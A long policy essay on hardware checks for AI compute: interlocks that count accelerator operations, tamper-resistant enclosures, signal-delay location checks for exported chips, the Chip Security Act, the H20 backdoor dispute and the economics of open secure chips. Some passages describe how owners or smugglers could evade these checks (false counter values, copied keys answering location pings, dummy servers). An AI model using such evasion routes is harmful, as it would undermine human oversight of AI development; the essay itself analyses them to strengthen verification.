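1. The operator turns the accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. Its interlock then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
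2. The interlock adds the accelerator's operations to the count as it works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its full list of sessions and counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Listing each accelerator's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. The lists show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

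A developer might also export a half-trained model and bring it back disguised as ordinary data. The interlock would record a hash of all incoming data, and the developer could use the data only after an auditor vouched for them or a waiting period passed. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years to reach 10^27.

The second step is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get an accurate count from the accelerator's performance counters, the code it receives or its power use. A compromised accelerator could report false counter values. Power use is harder to fake but gives a less exact count.

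### Can the enclosure keep a state out?

The enclosure has to protect equipment that its owner may keep for years. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for tamper-responsive enclosures, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each Nvidia B200.

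A treaty might need less protection. If inspectors can visit, the enclosure only has to make it hard to open many machines secretly, and seals and cameras like those used in nuclear inspections might be enough. Stopping an owner who openly breaks the agreement is harder, because the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the owner can bypass the guard.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. They expect a version that fits existing accelerators to take two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. If manufacturers build it into new accelerators instead, replacing the older ones in leading AI development would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. As a rough guide, they suggest that the equipment should add no more than 1 to 2 per cent to a data centre's cost, or 5 per cent if regulators require it.

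### Inside the accelerator or beside it?

A guard on the accelerator's own die could monitor its work most closely and, like Caliptra, would have no exposed wires for an attacker to tamper with. But the guard would come from the same designer and foundry as the chip it is supposed to monitor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out the case for separate verification devices. Both sides could vet these devices, design them mainly for security and attach some versions to accelerators already in use. Features built into chips would reveal the most about their activity, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.

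FlexHEG can be implemented with separate hardware. Baker and colleagues use it as an example of a network tap, a separate device that intercepts data between chips. Petrie and Aarne also recommend starting with the network card, although they expect deeper integration to be more secure eventually. For an accelerator that one side already distrusts, a separate device seems the better choice because the information it captures, though possibly less complete, does not depend on the honesty of the accelerator's maker.

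Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking an agreement, which should be largely independent of one another:

1. security features built into the accelerators;
2. network taps;
3. sensors, such as power meters;
4. protected channels for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

In the third layer, separate hardware could check an accelerator's work without reading all of its traffic. The owner declares what the machines did, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust reruns part of that work. Inspectors also use power readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 80 per cent of that total, the owner has to explain the rest. The method depends on good estimates of how efficiently the machines ran, and on detecting data and code designed to fool the partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list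 both as unsolved research problems.

A device can report only on an accelerator it is attached to, so a state could declare one data centre and hide another. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help most in finding hidden data centres. They need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

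### Project Sovereign's small chip

All these guards need a chip that suspicious users can check for themselves. Project Sovereign, a small group in San Francisco, plans to make one as a chiplet, a small die that a manufacturer can package beside larger ones. *Sudo ML*, a profile by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports the project, names Sudo ML and Quintus Kilbourn as the people behind it. They want users to confirm that a chip runs as intended without trusting its manufacturer or a cloud provider. The profile describes silicon still in development and mentions no test results.

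The chiplet's small size is the most convincing part of the plan. At the speed measured for a 28-nanometre chip, a microscope would take about 16 days to image a chiplet of 10 square millimetres, compared with three and a half years for an H100 die. If the designers used an older process with an open PDK, they could also publish the layout for inspectors to compare with the images.

An older process would also make the chiplet slower. The chiplet could hold keys and sign statements, but it might not be able to handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a second. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guard could inspect a sample of the traffic and leave the encryption to faster circuits, but users would then have to trust those circuits too.

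Pavona, an open design for roots of trust from the industry group GlobalPlatform, takes the opposite approach. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How Pavona Composes Secure Silicon Aligned With FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes it as a step towards production at a leading-edge process. Using such a process should make Pavona faster and easier to combine with modern accelerators, but its layout would have to stay secret.

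### American plans to locate exported chips

A more immediate use of hardware checks for governments is finding smuggled accelerators. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Shortly before a bill to require location checks appeared in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

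That bill, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting servers to China. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed it.

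The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. A separate rule already requires exporters to get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026 (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)).

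The Chip Security Act could allow measures other than a tracker in the silicon. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March version, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and regular visits by auditors would count. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. A data centre that knew the date could borrow servers to replace missing ones or, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did, put out dummies.

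### How a chip can show where it is

The strictest option is a location check by signal delay. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after t milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than

300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a landmark in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. If a chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres.

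A late reply proves much less, because a slow network can delay a reply as much as a long distance can. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot find a missing one. It also depends on the chip's secret key. Someone who copied the key could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer near the landmark to reply in its place. Nor can the check detect a Chinese company renting a chip over the internet while the chip stays in the right building.

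Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the method is ready. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

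Nvidia's conduct suggests that Foster is right about the basic technology. On 30 November 2026, it announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is good evidence that the method works with cooperative operators, but weaker evidence of how well it would work against a smuggler who tampers with the server.

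### Nvidia, China and the H20

Chinese officials saw the American plans as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The agency pointed to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China published no technical evidence of any.

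A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. His best argument is that criminals and hostile states could discover any secret way in, whoever asked for it, and one flaw could then expose hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world. Reber accepted monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Fleet Intelligence fits that description better than a hidden circuit because the operator can see it, but a cloud company that has to run it is hardly agreeing freely.

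Supporters of the American bill reply that a location check need not give anyone control of a chip. They also argue that it could increase trade, because officials who could confirm where chips were could approve more sales to countries they now regard as risky. CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group for AI safety, says that without such a check officials must either restrict exports broadly, which helps Chinese competitors, or approve more sales and accept large-scale smuggling.

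China's best case against the H20 is that a Chinese buyer cannot read the chip's design or most of its firmware, and the seller has to obey a government that wants more control over exported chips. Crypto AG's customers had also relied on a foreign supplier's word. The buyer's suspicion is reasonable whether or not the H20 has a backdoor, which remains unproven. China also wants to promote its own accelerators, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk.

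### Would an open, jointly audited guard settle the dispute?

An open guard would address the complaint about secrecy, at least for the guard itself. Experts from both sides could read its design, inspect chips they chose at random and confirm that the location check has no other function.

A guard under the buyer's control could stop a closed accelerator from contacting Nvidia or receiving unexpected commands, which would make a remote kill switch harder to use. But it could not rule out a trigger hidden in ordinary data, or a circuit that stops the chip on a certain date without receiving any message. China could therefore accept the guard and still distrust Nvidia's H20.

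Openness also does not determine who controls the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the enclosure's self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then disable the chip by refusing to sign the next one, even if the chip's design were public.

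Requiring both countries to approve each update would not solve this. It would prevent either from imposing a new rule alone, but either could stop the accelerators by withholding its signature. If updates were voluntary, the accelerators would keep running, but either country could block the repair of a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which an accelerator would keep working at reduced speed. They acknowledge that a flaw in this fallback could not be repaired without the users' cooperation.

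The mechanism most likely to satisfy both sides would therefore only sign replies to location checks, with no connection that could stop the accelerator. The American government would learn which chips had failed to answer and could send inspectors or refuse further sales to their owner. This would help a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore show that it has kept its chips. It would be of little use to a buyer in China, where a legally sold H20 is already where it is allowed to be and the worry is about what else the chip can do.

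## Why are secure and open chips still rare?

Designers can download open processor cores, an open root of trust and free software that turns them into a chip layout, but few companies sell the resulting chips. Making one costs millions of dollars and requires the consent of suppliers who prefer secrecy. Most customers would probably still choose a cheaper closed chip.

### The bill before the first chip

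Commercial EDA software costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year to license, according to Flashbots. Masks are an additional expense, and their price depends heavily on the process. A reader of Huang's blog, bunnie studios, put a full set for a 180-nanometre process at less than $90,000, whereas a leading-edge set costs about $40 million. In the post the reader was replying to, Huang expected the 22-nanometre chip that now carries the Baochip-1x to cost more than $20 million to tape out. Large chips cost far more, and the consultancy International Business Strategies has put a typical design, including software, at about $51 million for 28 nanometres and $542 million for 5 nanometres.

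A company with many customers can absorb such sums. Twenty million dollars adds $2 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10 million of them, but $2,000 if it sells 10,000.

The reader asked Huang why a security chip needs a 22-nanometre process, since trust matters more than speed and an older process with an open PDK would let outsiders check every transistor. He replied that a chip made on an older process would be larger and might cost 40 times as much, say $200 instead of $5. He also considers the older processes too slow for some newer cryptography, including post-quantum algorithms.

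For small production runs, though, Huang's figures favour the older process. If $200 and $5 were the costs of making each chip, and the up-front costs were $90,000 and $20 million, the totals would be equal at

(20,000,000 − 90,000) ÷ (200 − 5) ≈ 102,000 chips

This comparison makes the older process look cheaper than it is, because the $90,000 excludes design work. A government that wanted a few thousand guard chips to verify a treaty might still pay less for a fully auditable design than for a 22-nanometre one, but a phone maker would not.

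Huang avoided most of the cost by sharing Crossbar's masks. He writes on bunnie studios that he raised no venture capital, and a lack of money still limits production. The first fully tested batch was to come from two wafers, enough for a few thousand chips, and he expected no more stock until late 2026. Few designers will find a company willing to share its masks, and those who do have to accept that company's closed parts.

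High costs also make companies wary of open circuits. Crossbar kept an Arm core on the chip because that core had already worked in millions of products, while the open Vexriscv core came without a warranty. If the chip had relied on Vexriscv alone, one fatal mistake in the core could have wasted the whole $20 million.

### Permission to publish

Even a designer with enough money needs suppliers' permission to publish a chip's layout, because foundries' secrecy agreements cover it. Flashbots adds that process design kits (PDKs) often come certified for particular electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which makes it harder to switch to open tools.

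Some companies would keep their designs secret even without these agreements. Huang notes that most start-ups in this business end up selling themselves to a larger company, and designs that anyone can download are harder to sell at a high price. Publication also attracts security researchers, whose findings bring bad publicity that a closed chip may avoid even if it has the same flaws.

Flashbots argued that foundries would lose little by opening PDKs for processes of around 28 nanometres, and thought it realistic that some would do so within two years. The closest so far is the 55-nanometre kit for ICsprout. Foundries may be holding back partly because the 28-nanometre generation still attracts customers, which gives them good reason to protect it. Flashbots described it as the last generation at which transistors became cheaper, and said TSMC was trying to move customers with older designs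 onto it.

Secrecy has legitimate uses. Huang accepts it for military equipment, where delaying an enemy by a few weeks can matter and the owner controls who receives the hardware. The case for secrecy is weaker for bank cards, because banks give them to millions of people, including criminals who can study them for as long as they like. AI servers fall somewhere between the two. Operators can guard and track them, but a state that stole one could also study it for as long as it liked.

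### How a published design loses points

Banks and governments rarely judge a security chip themselves. They ask for a certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard under which an approved laboratory examines the product. Huang complains that the system favours closed chips because it rates a flaw as less serious if the attacker cannot read the source code.

The scoring rules largely support him. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains how laboratories score an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, sample chips and knowledge of the design it requires. They score working out the attack separately from repeating it on another chip. A chip can get the highest rating only if every attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31.

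Suppose an expert can work out an attack in just under a month and repeat it within a day, using equipment that costs more than €200,000:

| Requirement | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than ten chips | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

The attack scores 26 points before the laboratory considers knowledge of the design. If the attacker also needs a design file that the maker shows only to a few teams, the laboratory adds six points, and the total of 32 earns the chip the highest rating. If the maker has published the file, the laboratory adds nothing, and the same circuit misses that rating.

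A similar rule applies to practice chips, on which an attacker can run any code or switch off protections. An attack that needs practice chips scores up to nine points more if the maker keeps them inside the company than if anyone can buy them. This could hurt a chip like the Baochip-1x, which Huang sells to programmers so they can run their own code on it.

Some credit for secrecy is reasonable, but if the file leaks, the attack immediately becomes six points easier on every chip already sold, and the maker cannot make the file secret again.

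Another rule, ALC_DVS.2, requires the measures "necessary to protect the confidentiality and integrity" of the design "in its development environment" (Common Criteria, 2012). Flashbots objects that this rule explicitly rewards unpublished designs, but the text is less strict than that. A developer could argue that published RTL needs no confidentiality, while the layout and the keys still do. ENISA's draft also accepts that some designs may be "public source". An open chip can therefore earn a certificate, but the rules make a high rating harder to get.

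Several open projects are trying to build secure chips. OpenTitan says its design supports certification at level EAL4+, with the highest rating for resistance to attack, but this is a design goal and not a certificate. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* says the institute tested the chip at a site certified to EAL7, the top level, but that certificate belongs to the laboratory. A sister institute, Fraunhofer IIS, offers an OpenTitan-based chip design called *CC EAL4+ RISC-V secure element*. The institute's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* says its secure element has yet to undergo physical tests.

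lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* offers certification bodies and laboratories a shared set of open tests. This could make evaluations easier to repeat, but it does not change the points. A more direct reform would be to score every chip as if the attacker already had the design, which is how cryptographers judge ciphers. Makers of closed chips would then lose points, and they have a strong voice in the system. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025), a draft update of the standard requirements for security chips. They have the expertise for the job, but they also compete with open designs.

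### Why buyers don't pay for what they can't see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how good used cars can disappear from a market where buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Secure chips have the same problem. Suppose a secure chip costs $2 more to make and is worth $3 more to its buyer. If only half the chips advertised as secure really are, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most

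0.5 × $3 = $1.50

extra. An honest maker loses 50 cents on each chip and eventually stops making them. The share of secure chips then falls, and buyers will pay even less.

An open design could help by letting experts check the maker's claims, but only if buyers care enough to pay for it. Huang would bet that 99.99 per cent of users would choose a closed $5 chip from a reputable company over a slower, fully auditable one for $200. That figure is a guess, and a smaller price difference would presumably lead more people to choose the auditable chip. Still, he expects a cheap, mostly verifiable chip to drive a fully verifiable one out of the market.

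A published flaw could also expose the chipmaker to tens of millions of dollars in recalls, replacements and legal costs, whereas a single bank customer might lose the contents of one account. Traditional security chips cannot receive firmware updates, so fixing a flaw can mean replacing every chip. Huang thinks a maker that can repair its chips through updates after sale has less reason to fear outsiders who look for mistakes.

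CHERI, which limits the memory each pointer can reach, faces a similar problem. Chipmakers wait for customers to ask for it, and software companies wait for chips to run on. In 2019 the British government committed about £70 million to a programme called Digital Security by Design to break this deadlock, and industry promised another £117 million. The programme paid for Arm's Morello boards and helped companies try their software on them. This produced good evidence that the technology works and removed much of the technical risk, but it did not create a big enough market for a large manufacturer. The first commercial chips came from a start-up, not from Arm.

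### Leaving Nvidia's software

A company that builds an open accelerator also has to persuade programmers to use it. Nvidia has developed CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, since 2006, and many AI programs rely on CUDA libraries tuned for particular chips. Common tools such as PyTorch hide some differences between accelerators, but a developer who switches still has to rewrite custom code, check that the results match and find out why some operations run slower.

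The largest AI companies can afford this. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. But TPUs and Trainium are closed too. The companies chose them for cost, supply and performance, so ending dependence on Nvidia's software would not by itself make accelerators more open.

RISC-V is common in data centres as a small helper core but still rare as a server's main processor. The French cloud company Scaleway began renting out RISC-V servers in 2024, built on the T-Head cores that turned out to have the GhostWrite flaw. Alibaba announced a faster server core, the C930, in 2025. That year Nvidia said it would make CUDA work on machines with RISC-V main processors. This removes an important obstacle for RISC-V servers, but it gives their owners another reason to buy Nvidia's closed GPUs.

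### RISC-V between Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Governments like RISC-V because no foreign company can withdraw their licence to use it. China is especially exposed, since American companies control x86 and export rules can limit its access to Arm's best cores. Reuters reported in 2025 that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips nationwide. The same year, a €240 million European project called DARE began developing RISC-V processors for supercomputers and AI. But some processors meant to increase national independence still use proprietary designs, such as SiPearl's Rhea1, a European server processor with Arm cores.

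In 2023, US lawmakers from both parties called for limits on American companies' work with China on RISC-V. They feared that China was using the open standard to get around export controls. But the specification is public, and RISC-V's governing body had moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. A ban could therefore keep American engineers out of discussions about the standard without cutting off China's access to it.

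Openness eases tension between the United States and China because neither has to depend on the other's instruction set, but it also adds tension because the United States loses a way to put pressure on China. That loss is fairly small for advanced AI chips. A Chinese company can design a RISC-V accelerator without anyone's permission, but it still needs a foundry that can make it, and American export rules restrict both foundry services and manufacturing equipment.

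Political suspicion also makes trusted open chips harder to sell. An American agency may reject a Chinese core even if it can read all of the source code. That suspicion has some basis, since T-Head's published code did not match its chips. A published layout and independent inspection would address the concern much better than an open instruction set does.

### After Efabless

Small designers can reduce the cost of masks by joining a shared run, where the organiser puts many designs on one set of masks and divides the bill. If 40 designers shared a $90,000 set equally, each would pay $2,250, plus a share of the cost of wafers, packaging and testing.

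Efabless organised such runs on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Google paid for the early ones, and designers with open projects could take part for free. Efabless later sold places for about $10,000 each. It closed in 2025 after failing to raise more money, leaving some customers' chips unfinished.

Several smaller services have taken over parts of its work. ChipFoundry revived the SkyWater runs, and Tiny Tapeout, which helps students and hobbyists put very small circuits on a shared chip, moved to IHP's process. Tim Ansell, who had led Google's work on open PDKs, started Wafer.space, which offered 1,000 chips in a GlobalFoundries 180-nanometre process for about $7,000, or about $7 each. That is cheap enough for a small product as well as a prototype.

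The new services make the system less dependent on one company, but they still rely on a few old processes and the foundries' goodwill. Grants also matter at this scale. For example, the Dutch foundation NLnet gave money to Huang's work on infrared inspection.

### What has got open chips into production

OpenTitan progressed furthest because Google, one of its developers, was also a large customer. In February 2024, nine partners, including the chipmaker Nuvoton and the storage companies Seagate and Western Digital, announced the first validated chips, according to EP&T Magazine's *First open-source silicon project reaches commercial availability* (2024). Nuvoton began production for Google a year later.

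Even with a guaranteed buyer, OpenTitan took more than six years from its launch to ship in Chromebooks. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's RTL Freeze* counts more than 165 contributors and 1.5 million lines of code. Few start-ups could pay for that much work, but the next company to use the design gets most of it free. Co-founder Dominic Rizzo told The Stack that Apple, Intel and Qualcomm can already build such security for themselves, and that an open design lets other companies do the same and share the cost of maintaining the design.

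Google also points out that customers can buy OpenTitan from several suppliers or have it manufactured independently. This gives large buyers a commercial reason to support an open design, even if their own customers do not care about security. It may be the most reliable incentive, because it does not depend on anyone paying extra for security they cannot see.

Smaller customers need support as well as a chip. Nuvoton's Ran Klier told The Stack that selling OpenTitan on the open market would take far more support and services, and called it "a long term product". Google has its own engineers to integrate the chip, but a maker of industrial sensors would expect the supplier to help.

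Large buyers could do the same for AI accelerators. Baker and colleagues list developing open, carefully vetted security features and getting them adopted in leading AI chips as separate challenges. Cloud companies that order accelerators by the hundred thousand could require an open root of trust in the chips they buy. Google and Microsoft already have a suitable design in Caliptra.

Governments can also set conditions for suppliers. The American deadline of January 2027 for quantum-resistant equipment in national security systems gives chipmakers a target date and a paying customer. A similar rule could require suppliers to publish the RTL of a root of trust, or at least let independent laboratories inspect it. Subsidies could carry the same condition, but the main American and European chip-factory programmes were designed to increase production rather than openness.

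The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Those that don't will risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Fraunhofer IIS already advertises its secure element as compliant with the act.

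The act should weaken one argument for secrecy, although it does not require anyone to publish a design. A manufacturer that has to find and repair flaws anyway gains more from outside help. But the act could also make Common Criteria more influential, because it classes secure elements as critical products, for which the European Commission can require a security certificate. If the scoring rules stay as they are, more makers of open chips will have to compete under them.

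### Could it take less than a decade?

Huang estimates that fully open chips will need more than a decade to compete on price. That is plausible, given how long OpenTitan took even with Google's backing.

AI-assisted design is the strongest reason to expect faster progress. Verification takes about two-thirds of a chip's design time and consists largely of writing tests and properties that software can check. If AI halved verification time, an 18-month project would take about 12 months. AI could also help small teams with other work that needs a lot of skilled labour but no one's permission, such as improving open EDA tools and writing open replacements for the blocks they now license, like the Baochip-1x's bus.

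AI does much less to lower the remaining barriers. Masks cost the same whether a person or AI designs the circuit, and a foundry's secrecy agreement also applies to layouts made by AI. Cheaper design might help closed chips more than open ones, because their makers can use the same AI tools with better process design kits (PDKs).

Foundries could start publishing their process design kits (PDKs) for commercial reasons. Companies are adding capacity for older processes, especially in China, and a foundry with idle machines might publish a PDK to attract designers. TSMC began volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011, so many of the original patents on 28-nanometre manufacturing should expire by the early 2030s, although trade secrets can last longer.

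It therefore seems possible to build a competitive open security chip in less than ten years, particularly if a large buyer commits to it early. An open accelerator that could rival Nvidia's, however, would need a leading-edge process design kit (PDK) that its designers were free to publish. No foundry offers one, and the few companies that can make such chips earn much of their money by keeping their processes secret.
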